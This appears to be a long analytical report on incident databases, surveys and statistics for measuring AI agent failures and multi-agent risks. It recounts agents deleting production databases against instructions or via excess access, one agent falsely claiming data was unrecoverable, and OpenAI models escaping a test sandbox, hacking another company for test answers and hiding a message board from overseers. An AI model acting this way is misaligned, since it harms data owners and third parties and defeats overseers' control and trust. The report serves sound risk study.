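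Claude saw the conversation that led up to each call, so it could in principle have detected an agent's own earlier mistake. It could not see what happened afterwards or link the call to the work of other agents in the same team. It rated how much harm an action could do, not whether the action was a mistake. The data therefore measure exposure to risk, not how often agents fail or how often failures cascade. To measure cascades, a laboratory would need to link the requests of all the agents in a run and find out how the run ended.

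Later data from the laboratories do not fill this gap. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, recorded between October 2025 and April 2026. Complete sessions are better suited to studying compounding error, but Anthropic mainly studied whether people without coding experience can direct an agent through complex work. OpenAI's figures on research tasks show how often its agents succeeded, but not how their failures affected other work.

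OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to build new tests. According to OpenAI, the failures occurred because a persistent model has more opportunities to take unwanted actions. This is good evidence that short tests can miss failures, but it doesn't show how common those failures are.

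### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from the development platform Replit. He described what happened in public posts at the time. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a blog post that quotes an interview-based article about the case, adds that the app and its database were on Replit and that Lemkin had worked with the agent for nine days.

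The project was under a freeze, so nothing in the live system was supposed to change. The agent nevertheless wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Lemkin's posts as recounted by Fortune (2025). When Lemkin questioned the agent, it reported that it had run unauthorised commands and that the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried anyway and got his data back, according to the technology blogger Vanlightly. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, already described a rollback feature that reverses changes to both the database and the code.

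The agent deleted the database against instructions and also gave false advice about recovery. The false advice could have done more harm than the deletion, because a user who believed it would have given up on data that could still be recovered.

The freeze failed for a different reason. It seems to have been only an instruction, since the agent could still change live data. If Replit had removed that ability during the freeze, the same decision by the agent would not have deleted anything. The backup worked, so missing backups were not the problem.

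The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, lists the case as incident 1152, with five reports. The incident's title includes the phrase "Loss of Production Data" but leaves out that Lemkin recovered the data.

### Two cases of excessive access

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) summarises press reports of an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. A coding agent running on a Claude Opus model was supposed to work only in a test environment. When it ran into a problem with a credential, it sent a destructive command to the company's live infrastructure without asking anyone. Within nine seconds, it had deleted the production database and its backups. Recovery took more than two days and relied partly on a three-month-old copy stored elsewhere, so PocketOS permanently lost some recent data.

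The agent's mistake was to delete data in response to an access problem. But an agent assigned to a test environment should not have had access to live data, and no single agent should have been able to delete both the database and its backups. The backups failed together with the database, which is the same weakness that three reviewers have when they share a model, although only one agent was involved here.

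Nine seconds is also too short for the supervision Anthropic found among experienced users, who let the agent work and interrupt when something looks wrong. Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point, quoted by ITPro, argues that an agent needs its own account, with only the permissions its work requires and a real-time record of its actions. The narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, while the record would only have helped the company reconstruct events afterwards.

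*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon's Kiro agent, while fixing a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. Halamish and Tokarev report that the agent decided to "delete and recreate" part of the live environment. The resulting outage lasted about 13 hours and affected a service for analysing cloud costs in mainland China.

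PocketOS's customers could not operate normally because their reservations had disappeared, and Amazon's outage also affected people who had never used Kiro. Both failures spread to other organisations because those organisations depended on the damaged service, just as a human engineer's mistake would have spread. Neither account describes a second agent acting on the error.

### The agents that shared findings at OpenAI

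On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed an incident involving two of its models. According to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the models left an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test, reached the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test.

Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, reviewed the incident in August, after OpenAI researchers had presented more details at a security conference. The agents had set up a hidden message board to share what they had found, and some used methods that others had posted. In its recorded reasoning, one agent gave its peers' participation as a reason to continue. OpenAI once cleared the message board without realising what it was, and the agents later set it up again.

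This case is much closer to a cascade than the deletions were, because information and perhaps bad behaviour passed from one agent to another and the effects reached a second company. The shared methods clearly increased what the agents could do, and Anderson thinks some agents might have failed without them. It is less certain whether the group also made its members behave worse. An agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already exploring ways to cheat, so the agents that read it were not a random sample. Researchers could separate the group's influence from this selection effect by running the same agents with and without access to one another's messages.

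The test conditions also differed from ordinary use, because OpenAI had deliberately switched off monitoring during these evaluations and used models that were less likely to refuse cybersecurity tasks. The incident shows that agents can coordinate in this way, but not how often agents in released products would do so. It also overlaps with misalignment, since the models obtained answers by means that OpenAI had not intended. In July, OpenAI (2026) said that METR and the research organisation Redwood Research were working with it on an outside assessment of the models' behaviour.

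Anderson also describes tests at the UK AI Security Institute in which copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated with agents in other test runs, although the runs should have been independent. Anderson's second example is a hacking group that divided an espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. That was misuse, but it relied on a structural weakness, because a monitor that checked each subtask separately could miss the campaign's purpose.

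Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems. One had gone unnoticed for months. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that these models had not broken out of their test environment, because a configuration error had accidentally given them internet access. They still should not have entered other organisations' systems.

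### OpenAI's pauses

In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and introduced new procedures. According to Fortune (2026), monitoring tools would alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff would have to pause the run unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false.

On 20 September, an agent in a training exercise meant to be offline gained limited internet access and sent an outside chatbot a request for help. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that the automatic shutdown did not trigger and that staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert. The August procedures allowed a fifth of that time for ruling out a false alarm.

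OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had closed the gap and tested the system further. The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

A single agent caused the September incident, so it was not a cascade between agents, but it was still a structural failure of a kind because OpenAI's safety argument relied on several protections working together. The network restrictions had a gap, and monitoring raised an alert that did not lead to a prompt stop. Monitoring would have passed a test that checked only whether it could detect the activity.

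Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would be as open as it could, but that where its agents had found vulnerabilities in other companies' systems, those companies would decide whether to disclose them. Incidents that cross from one organisation to another may therefore be especially likely to stay out of the public record.

### Cyera's 188 cases

The largest count of harm without an attacker comes from Halamish and Tokarev, who work for the data-security company Cyera. They collected 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, drawing on the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, safety research, the security press and online discussions of failures. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, select relevant cases and group them, and the research team then reviewed the results by hand. They describe 344 cases as verified and relevant to businesses, and say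 188 of these involved no outside attacker.

Their account gives 188 as both the number of cases in which autonomous AI harmed an organisation without an attacker and the number of cases that involved companies' live systems. These groups need not be the same, since an attacker can also use an agent to damage a live system.

Halamish and Tokarev list 59 cases of poor access control or bypassed safeguards, 22 of exposed data and 137 of real-world damage. These add up to 218, which matches neither total. If the categories cover the 188 cases, some cases must appear in more than one. If they cover the 344, at least 126 have no category.

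Some events may also appear more than once under different descriptions. The collection contains three reports of agents stuck in endless loops that each ran up a bill of exactly $47,000. The first concerns a research system built with the software LangChain, the second a team of agents, and the third a data-processing loop that made 2.3 million calls in a weekend. The first two may well describe the same event, since a research system can also be a team of agents, although three companies could have lost the same amount.

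Several examples fit the definition poorly. In one, an agent deleted much of the C: drive of a user's Windows computer, which is serious but not obviously harm to a business. In another, records from the repair company Sears Home Services were exposed in a publicly accessible database, which sounds more like badly configured storage than an agent's action. A trading agent that lost 62% of its capital in 17 days may simply have made bad investments. Many of the other examples come from users' first-hand complaints on GitHub, which often nobody else has checked.

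The sources can contain entries that are not incidents. For example, *AI Agents Cause Security Incidents and Raise Corporate Risk Concerns* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes a security company's survey of other companies rather than a particular event. Manual review should remove such entries, but they are why a large number of raw records means little.

Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, followed by a sharp rise from December. They link the rise to the spread of coding agents, which is plausible. More use would produce more incidents even if agents became safer, and growing interest in the subject would lead people to report more incidents.

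Cyera has a commercial interest in counting many incidents, which gives it a reason to define them broadly. Its post *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) belongs to a series that presents the problem alongside the launch of the company's product Agent Guardian. The deletions at PocketOS and elsewhere are still real, and Halamish and Tokarev are probably right that companies keep many incidents quiet, especially exposed passwords and excessive permissions that caused no visible damage. The list may therefore include cases that do not belong in it and still omit most of those that do.

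### What public databases leave out

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, used stricter rules. They searched 17 kinds of source and found 602 candidates, then merged 115 duplicates to leave 487 records. Each record must have a source the team could retrieve and a supporting quotation. The registry also separates real harm from researchers' demonstrations that harm is possible. The team's employer also sells security products for agents, which they disclose as a conflict of interest.

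Of the 487 records, 92 are failures without an attacker, and 87 of those caused real harm. But many involve self-driving vehicles and other physical systems that do not use generative AI. Where a generative AI system itself took the action, 38 records are failures without an attacker and 34 caused real harm. That is about a fifth of Cyera's 188, although the registry covers a longer period.

The gap shows how much a count depends on the rules for sources and definitions. It does not prove that Cyera's number is five times too high, because Kumar and colleagues may have missed complaints on GitHub that Cyera found, and they counted a campaign or coordinated disclosure as one record however many people it affected.

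In the registry, real harm occurred in 8% of records about assistants, 24% of those about semi-autonomous systems and 54% of those about fully autonomous ones. Much of this difference comes from the types of record in each group. Most records about assistants come from researchers who demonstrated a weakness or reported it to the developer, and such records rarely involve real harm. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full catalogue so that each group had the same mix of record types, the shares became 42%, 34% and 45%. The adjusted figures still do not measure risk, because the number of agents in each group that worked without incident is unknown.

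A single prolific source can also change the results. One independent research site accounts for 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, and none of the 75 involved real harm. Excluding that site would raise the share of records with real harm from 24% to 31%. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes on its website that counts reflect who publishes rather than who is attacked.

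Wang, Zhu and colleagues started with 3,754 records from two public databases and kept 695 incidents, far more than the registry contains. They define an agent broadly, and include a 2023 case in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for a journalist. Their search also missed cases. In a sample of 280 records it had passed over, 23 qualified, which suggests that it missed about 230 in total.

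One database had 20 incidents with "agent" in the title and the other had 16, but only six appeared in both. Ecologists use such overlaps to estimate the size of an animal population. If the two sets of incidents had been collected independently, the estimated total would be 20 × 16/6, or about 53, compared with the 30 in the two databases combined. The true number is probably higher, because both databases rely on press reports and so tend to include the same well-publicised cases. Incidents that companies never disclosed cannot appear in either.

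Better reporting would need the companies involved to cooperate. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a plan by more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, for a common reporting system. Participating companies would have to disclose certain incidents and keep detailed records of what went wrong. These records could show whether an error passed through several agents, which press reports rarely can.

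### Spreading failures and excessive access

*The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for how companies should govern agents, offers the most direct comparison between failures of single agents and failures that arise from interactions between agents. It classifies 62 documented incidents by the main layer of control that failed. The main problem was the control of a single agent in 52 incidents and the interaction between agents in seven. Interaction was a secondary factor in another ten, so it played some part in 17 of the 62 (27%).

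These numbers probably understate the role of interaction between agents. The coding rule assigns each incident to the earliest layer that could have interrupted the failure, and the earliest layer is control of the single agent. The €125,000 payment would therefore count as a single-agent failure if better control of the payer could have stopped it. The figures also include attacks, such as hostile instructions passed from one agent to another, so 17 is not the number of accidental cascades.

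Language models did the initial coding, and the result depended partly on which model was used. When a model from a second company repeated the coding, the resulting review added 13 incidents that the original coding had excluded. One later dropped out, and the remaining 12 make up about a fifth of the final collection.

*Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) comes closer to the technical causes, covering 150 incidents with documented root causes from open-source projects and companies' live systems. About ten (6.7%) were timeout cascades, in which delays in a tool spread to other parts of the system, and nine (6.0%) were endless retries or deadlocks. But the collection includes only incidents involving at least two interacting AI components, so it cannot show how common such failures are among all incidents. A component can also be something other than an agent, such as a program that searches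 documents.

| Collection | Cases | What a case needs |
|---|---|---|
| Halamish and Tokarev | 344 | Harm to an organisation from an AI system |
| Kumar and colleagues | 487 | A retrievable source and supporting quotation, but not necessarily harm |
| Wang, Zhu and colleagues | 695 | A harmful failure between an agent and a person |
| *The CASE Framework* | 62 | Several autonomous steps and a detailed account of the failure |
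| *Compound AI System Reliability* | 150 | At least two interacting AI components and a known cause |

Cyera's categories give a rough range for the number of cases in which a single agent had too much access. The narrowest count is the 59 cases of poor access control and bypassed safeguards. Adding the 65 cases of deletion, which Halamish and Tokarev attribute overwhelmingly to coding agents working without a confirmation step, gives at most 124. Some cases may appear in both categories, and a few agents may have had exactly the access they needed and used it badly.

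The best available counts are therefore 17 incidents in which interaction between agents played some part, and 59 to 124 in which an agent probably had too much access. These counts come from collections with different rules, so a ratio between them would be meaningless. None of the collections has a separate count of accidental failures that spread between agents in ordinary use. Among the individual cases, the OpenAI incident has the clearest evidence of spread, but it happened in a test. The closest example from ordinary use is the team of agents whose loop cost $47,000, if that report is accurate.

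Excessive access is probably the more common cause of the damage reported so far, but it is also much easier to recognise. When an agent deletes a database, the owner notices within minutes and the log contains the command. If a reading agent passes a wrong amount to a paying agent, the log contains only an ordinary payment, and if anyone reports the error at all, they will probably attribute it to the paying agent.

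## Surveys and expert lists of risks

Surveys can reveal some of the incidents that databases miss, because a manager may tell a researcher about a failure that the company never announced. Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026) reports that 98% of organisations have had a disruptive incident involving an agent. Economist Enterprise, the part of The Economist Group that sells services to businesses, surveyed 804 decision-makers in nine countries in December 2025 and January 2026. The data-security company Rubrik supported the research.

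### What the 98% counts

The announcement does not define "disruptive" or specify a period for the incident. Respondents might have counted anything from an agent booking the wrong meeting room to one deleting a customer database. With 804 answers, sampling error is only about one percentage point, so most of the uncertainty comes from how respondents interpreted the question.

The figure is also the share of organisations with at least one incident, which depends heavily on how much they use agents. If a company's agents carry out 10,000 tasks a month, and each task independently has a 1 in 31,000 chance of going badly wrong, the company has a 98% chance of at least one such incident within a year. A company with equally reliable agents that runs 100 tasks a month has a 4% chance. The survey therefore can't provide a base rate of incidents per task, even if every respondent understood the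 question the same way.

All the respondents were vice-presidents or above at organisations that had annual revenue of at least $500 million and already ran agents. They are sensible people to ask about agent incidents, but the phrase "98% of organisations" leaves out these conditions, which are selective. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* puts the share of US businesses using AI of any kind between December 2025 and May 2026 at only 17% to 20%, and at about 37% among those with at least 250 employees.

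Two-thirds of the surveyed organisations lacked full visibility into their agents, so they may have missed some incidents or blamed agents for problems that had other causes.

Rubrik sells software that monitors agents and undoes their mistakes, so it benefits if companies believe that incidents are inevitable and recovery matters most. The announcement draws that conclusion, and Economist Enterprise planned to discuss the research in the opening keynote of a Rubrik conference the same day. The answers may still be accurate. The finding that only 30% had robust, fully tested ways to roll back agents' actions is probably more reliable than the 98%, because whether a company has tested its rollback is a matter of fact. Another 43% said that their recovery processes did not cover all agents or types of incident.

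### Other surveys

Three other surveys asked similar questions and got quite different answers. One was for AvePoint, which sells data-governance software, and Enterprise DNA reports its results. Osterman Research conducted that survey with 750 respondents across the Americas, Asia-Pacific, and Europe, the Middle East and Africa, according to its report *The State of AI 2026* (2026). The other two come from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, and from Okta, which sells software for managing logins and access and published its results in *AI Agents at Work 2026*.

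| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Economist Enterprise | A disruptive agent-related incident, with no period given | 98% |
| AvePoint, from Enterprise DNA | An agent-related security breach in the past 12 months | 88.4% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | An agent-related incident in the past year | 65% |
| Okta | An AI-related security incident or close call in the past year | 58% |

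Okta's figure was the lowest, even though its question covered all AI and included close calls, which should have made the figure one of the highest. The differences between the figures must come largely from who answered and how they read the question.

The Cloud Security Alliance also reports operational disruption in 43% of cases. If that is a share of the organisations that had an incident, about 28% of all respondents had a disruption within the year (0.43 × 0.65). The gap between 28% and 98% is too wide for "disruption" to mean the same thing in both surveys.

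These surveys are mostly about security. In AvePoint's survey, the most common agent incidents were data leaks and manipulation through malicious or untrusted inputs, each reported by about half of the affected organisations. None of the four headline figures separates accidents from attacks, or failures that spread between agents from failures of a single agent. Many companies would also struggle to make these distinctions if asked. Osterman Research found that 21.1% did not know whether their employees were using unsanctioned agents.

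### What official surveys ask

Official surveys have better samples or less commercial interest in the results, but the main British ones don't fill the gap. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, published a survey of AI in finance on 26 October 2026. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded, 105 of them to the full survey. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

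Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) adds that fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments. In most of these firms, the payer agent could do no more than recommend the €125,000 payment, and a person would have to send it. Neither summary gives a rate of agent incidents.

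The survey does help assess the risk of correlated failure, because it shows how much firms depend on the same suppliers. The three largest providers of model access accounted for 54% of reported provider relationships, and the three largest cloud and computing providers for 79%. These figures measure firms' exposure to a shared fault but don't show how often such faults occur.

The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the British government's technology department (DSIT), covers cyberattacks in general. According to a summary for businesses, *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26*, 69% of large businesses reported a breach, and 31% of all businesses were using, adopting or considering AI. Only 24% of those businesses had security measures for it. A survey like this could easily include a question about accidental agent failures.

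Regulators may get better numbers from mandatory reports. According to Legal 500, the FCA has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. Near-miss reports would be especially valuable because they include errors that somebody caught. To calculate an incident rate, the FCA would also have to collect data on how much firms use their agents.

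### How experts made their lists

Experts have used different approaches to list what could go wrong. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation, starts from agents' incentives. Agents that want the same outcome may fail to coordinate (miscoordination), agents with different goals may fight (conflict), and agents may cooperate when people want them to compete (collusion). The paper draws its evidence from real-world examples and experiments. The experiments with Claude agents described earlier have since produced both conflict and collusion.

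The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, began with a narrower setting. In 2025, Reid and colleagues at the institute considered only agents that one organisation controls, and mostly failures that come from unreliable models rather than deceptive ones. They named six failure modes:

- cascading reliability failures, in which one agent's mistakes spread to others
- communication failures between agents
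- monoculture collapse, in which similar models fail on the same inputs
- conformity bias, in which agents reinforce one another's errors
- deficient theory of mind, in which an agent wrongly assumes what another knows or wants
- mixed-motive dynamics, in which agents that each pursue a sensible goal produce a poor result together.

According to Help Net Security's *When AI agents interact, risk can emerge without warning*, researchers at Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems started with a theoretical classification of emergent behaviour, meaning large-scale behaviour that arises from small-scale interactions. They linked the types in this classification to risks in the research literature and simulations. One resulting pattern is a decline in quality when agents learn from one another's output. Another is the echo chamber, in which a group of agents keeps reinforcing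 the same limited information. The researchers illustrated the patterns with two scenarios, an electricity grid and a welfare system, but these are not evidence that the patterns occur.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, gives cascading failures their own entry in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The list is for people who defend software, so it mainly covers what an attacker could exploit.

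The most detailed list is in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an August 2026 report by the Australian government and the Gradient Institute. Reid and colleagues reviewed the literature and consulted organisations including online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups. They thank ten people for the consultations. They chose risks based on the strength of the current evidence and do not claim that the list is complete.

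According to the consultations, companies rarely built systems of coordinating agents as of mid-2026. Many had several agents, but these interacted mainly by accident, through shared documents, calendars or code. The main exception was coding, where one agent hands parts of a job to others. Customer-facing systems sometimes pass a request from one agent to the next, but usually only one agent is active at a time and it receives the whole original request. Many of the failures on these lists therefore concern systems that few companies yet run, which may partly explain why the incident collections contain so few cascades.

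The table compares the main headings of four lists. A dash means the list has no heading for that risk, though its text may still discuss it.

| Risk | Cooperative AI Foundation, 2025 | Gradient Institute, 2025 | Fraunhofer | Australian government, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that spread | Network effects | Cascading reliability failures | Strong coupling | Cascading reliability failures |
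| Misunderstandings | Miscoordination | Communication failures, deficient theory of mind | – | Communication failures |
| Shared weaknesses | – | Monoculture collapse | – | Model monoculture |
| Agreement on an error | – | Conformity bias | Echo chambers | False consensus |
| Clashing goals or overused resources | Conflict | Mixed-motive dynamics | Shared resource allocation | Shared resource management failure |
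| Collusion | Collusion | – | – | Algorithmic collusion |

### One organisation, several, or no common rules

The Australian report classifies deployments by the weakest governance shared by any two interacting agents. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment and agree to its rules, as sellers do in an online marketplace. In open environments, agents interact with unknown parties on the internet under no common authority.

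The invoice team falls under singular governance as long as the company runs the reader, the payer and the orchestrator. If the payer misbehaves, the company can inspect its records, change its permissions or switch it off. If a supplier's own agent sends the invoices and negotiates the due dates, the company can't see how that agent reached its figures or test it in advance, and it needs the supplier's cooperation to reverse a payment. Reid and colleagues warn that a company may miss this change, because a system built to deal with human customers becomes a multi-agent system as soon as a customer sends an agent.

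Fixed message formats are among the report's main remedies within one organisation, since an agent can stop when a field is empty instead of guessing. They are not enough between organisations, which also have to agree on what the fields mean. In the report's example, a buyer's agent orders coffee with the delivery date 03-07-2026 and the quantity 18. The buyer means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads 18 crates on 3 July. A format check would miss the mismatch because every field is filled in correctly.

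### Evidence behind the Australian list

Evidence for failures within one organisation includes a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a workspace. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, and Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. The four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

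This was a real cascade, with no attacker or planted error. Each agent lost more than eight hours of work. The cascade spread between models from different companies, so mixing model families did not prevent it. But this is a single case, from an experiment that gave its agents unusual freedom.

Other evidence is weaker than the report's wording suggests. Reid and colleagues call communication failures among the most common in agentic deployments and cite the MAST study's finding that about a third of failures involved misalignment between agents, but that study analysed benchmark runs. The report also presents a 60% rate of matching wrong answers as a finding about more than 350 models, but the rate comes from the 71 models on the smaller of the cited study's two leaderboards.

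The entry on cascading failures cites Barrak's study of a planner, an executor and a critic. In that study, a flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and later agents corrected few earlier errors. In the chains that Jamshidi and colleagues tested, however, errors mostly faded. The list does not mention this conflict.

For risks involving several organisations, the report's evidence comes mainly from simulations and older technology. In GovSim, a simulation by Piatti and colleagues, language models with neutral instructions usually exhausted a shared resource such as a fishery, although a sustainable strategy was available. For tacit collusion, the report cites German petrol stations, where margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three sellers after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms. Its example of destabilising feedback is the 2010 Flash Crash, which briefly wiped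 about $1 trillion off US shares. These last two cases show that automated systems can cause such harm, but neither involved language models, and today's agents might cause it more or less often.

### Open problems

Several of the open problems Reid and colleagues name concern testing. Testing a whole team of agents takes a lot of resources. Ten agents form 45 pairs that could interact and 20 agents form 190, before counting larger groups. Each situation also needs repeated runs, because the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. Researchers therefore simplify their simulations, and the results may not carry over to real use.

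Testing is even harder when the agents belong to different organisations. A company can write an imitation of a supplier's agent, but the test is only as good as the company's guesses about the original. The report proposes shared arenas in which organisations enter their own agents and let them interact over long periods. Suppliers of agent software may also adopt incompatible standards, for example for establishing an agent's identity, so that records from different organisations couldn't be combined.

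Approval procedures also fit agents badly, because risk assessors normally want a full list of what a system will do, and nobody can write one for a general-purpose agent. Many systems therefore never get beyond trials, or reach customers only after the company has restricted them to a narrow task. The report suggests assessing an agent's plans one by one, or letting it build up a record like an apprentice, though unlike an apprentice it can't be held responsible.

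There are two further problems that no single company can solve. Overseers can currently learn a lot from agents' written reasoning, but developers may train models in ways that make it less readable. Companies also rarely disclose the undramatic failures they discover internally, which the report considers the most useful for governance.

### What agreement among the lists is worth

The lists agree on a good deal, and all of them name spreading errors as a risk. But they are not independent, and another list drawn from the same papers adds little, just as another reviewer adds little if it shares a model with the others. The 2026 report has five authors, four of whom wrote the Gradient Institute's 2025 list, and the same government department supported both. The 2026 report cites the Cooperative AI Foundation for its types of collusion, and recommends OWASP's list and the guidance led by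 the Australian Signals Directorate. Its evidence includes many of the studies already discussed here, among them MAST, Who&When, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and *Agents of Chaos*.

The categories are also less settled than the matching headings suggest. Between July 2025 and August 2026, the Gradient Institute reclassified monoculture, conformity bias and mixed motives as conditions that make failures more likely, and made deficient theory of mind part of its explanation for communication failures. These changes are reasonable, but they show that listing six categories was a choice of presentation.

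Leaderboard data, a simulated market and official figures on shared suppliers offer support for correlated failure. *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), from the Bank of England's AI Consortium, record expert members' view that agents could cause correlated failures within and between firms even where the underlying models differ. The minutes cite no data for this view, so it is a reason to investigate the risk rather than further evidence of it.

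The lists are useful as checklists. For example, a company that has tested its invoice agents only one at a time could learn from any of the lists to test the agents together as well. But it couldn't learn which failure to expect most often. Experts could help by independently estimating how many failures of each kind a particular system will have in a year, and later comparing the estimates with what happened.

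## Risks that have been named but not measured

An expert needs a base rate to estimate how many failures a system will have in a year. Nobody has one for most of the risks on these lists. There are many incidents, but usually no record of how many runs had none.

### Incidents without a denominator

Suppose a registry collects 200 harmful agent failures in a year. That is one failure in 5,000 runs if agents completed one million runs that year, or one in 5 million if they completed one billion. A company whose invoice team completes 120,000 agent runs a year would expect 24 such failures a year at the higher rate and one about every 42 years at the lower rate.

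The figure of 200 is also uncertain, because incident collections miss failures that never become public and include doubtful ones. But even if only one failure in ten became public, that tenfold error would be much smaller than the thousandfold difference between the two estimates.

Companies that test self-driving cars in California report both their mileage and their disengagements, the occasions when a car leaves autonomous mode, so the number of disengagements per mile can be calculated. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, analysed 479 disengagements from December 2017 to November 2019.

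| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile, because its cars drove about 2.7 million miles. Zoox's cars drove about 98,000 miles, and its rate was seven times as high. Pan and colleagues also used the mileage to look for progress. Cruise's rate fell by about 7% a month and Pony AI's by about 14%, while Waymo's slight decline could have been due to chance. These rates still don't count cases where a car drives dangerously and nobody takes over.

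Car crash rates can be measured per mile driven, but there is no agreed unit for measuring how often agents fail. Pan and colleagues suggest task-hours or tool calls. The choice matters because a company that split each run into ten shorter ones could cut its failure rate per run to about a tenth without becoming any safer. Model providers can count calls but, as Anthropic found, can't reliably tell which calls belong to the same run. The companies that deploy the agents are better placed to count runs, but few publish any data.

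### How many clean runs are enough

A company that has never seen a particular failure can still put an upper limit on its rate. If the failure has probability p on every run, independently, the chance of n runs without one is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a clean record would turn up less than 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore treat 3/n as an upper bound with 95% confidence.

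If a model had no failures of this kind in the 130 airline runs that Rabanser and colleagues gave each model, that would rule out only failure rates above 2.3%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 runs without a failure, or about 474,000 if the test allows one. At ten minutes each, 300,000 runs take 50,000 hours of agent work, or three weeks for 100 agents in parallel. An agent could pass such a test and still fail this way in most years at a company with 120,000 runs a year.

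The runs also have to be independent. If the company gets its 300,000 runs by sending 3,000 invoices through the team 100 times each, and the agents handle a given invoice the same way every time, it has tested only 3,000 cases and the bound is 1 in 1,000. If repeated runs of the same invoice have a correlation of just 0.1, a standard correction from survey statistics reduces the 300,000 runs to the equivalent of about 27,500, and the bound is about 1 in 9,200. Runs from one month also share that month's conditions, so a March without failures is weak evidence about how the agents will handle year-end invoices.

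Pan and colleagues warn that evidence from one configuration may no longer hold once a company changes the model, a prompt or a tool. A company that completes 10,000 runs a month and gets a new model every two months has 20,000 runs per model, enough for a bound of about 1 in 6,700 at best. Older runs are still useful evidence if the change was small, but nobody knows in advance how useful.

Finally, the rule counts only failures that somebody notices. If checkers catch half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n.

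Pan and colleagues recommend concentrating tests on the conditions in which failures are most likely or most severe. This can reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose one invoice in 1,000 is badly faded. If the team handles 300 faded invoices without a mistake, its error rate on them is probably below 1 in 100, so faded invoices cause an error in fewer than 1 in 100,000 of all runs. Showing this with randomly chosen invoices would take about 300,000 tests. But the 300 tests cover only faded invoices, and engineers won't test for a failure that nobody has thought of.

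### When a few failures do most of the harm

Pan and colleagues describe the severity of agents' failures as heavy-tailed, meaning that most do little harm and a few are catastrophic. Average severity is then a poor summary of the risk. If 990 of 1,000 failures cost €100 each, nine cost €10,000 each and one costs €10 million, the average is about €10,200, but the worst failure accounts for 98% of the losses. An analyst who studied 100 of these failures at random would have a 90% chance of missing the worst one, and would then typically estimate the average at about €190.

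A common measure of risk multiplies the probability of a failure by its average severity. An agent that loses €100 in one run out of 100 gets the same score, €1 per run, as an agent that loses €1 million in one run out of a million. A company could treat the €100 losses as a running cost, but it might not survive losing €1 million. It would also need about three million runs without a €1 million loss to show that such losses occur less than once in a million runs.

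The closest measurements of severity are the ratings in the simulated airline tests, which don't measure actual losses. Extrapolating from ordinary success rates doesn't help either, since even the 99% time horizon is uncertain by a factor of 20. Better estimates would need data on actual losses from many companies, including small losses that rarely reach the press, because famous disasters alone make the typical failure look worse than it is.

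### Failures that cross company boundaries

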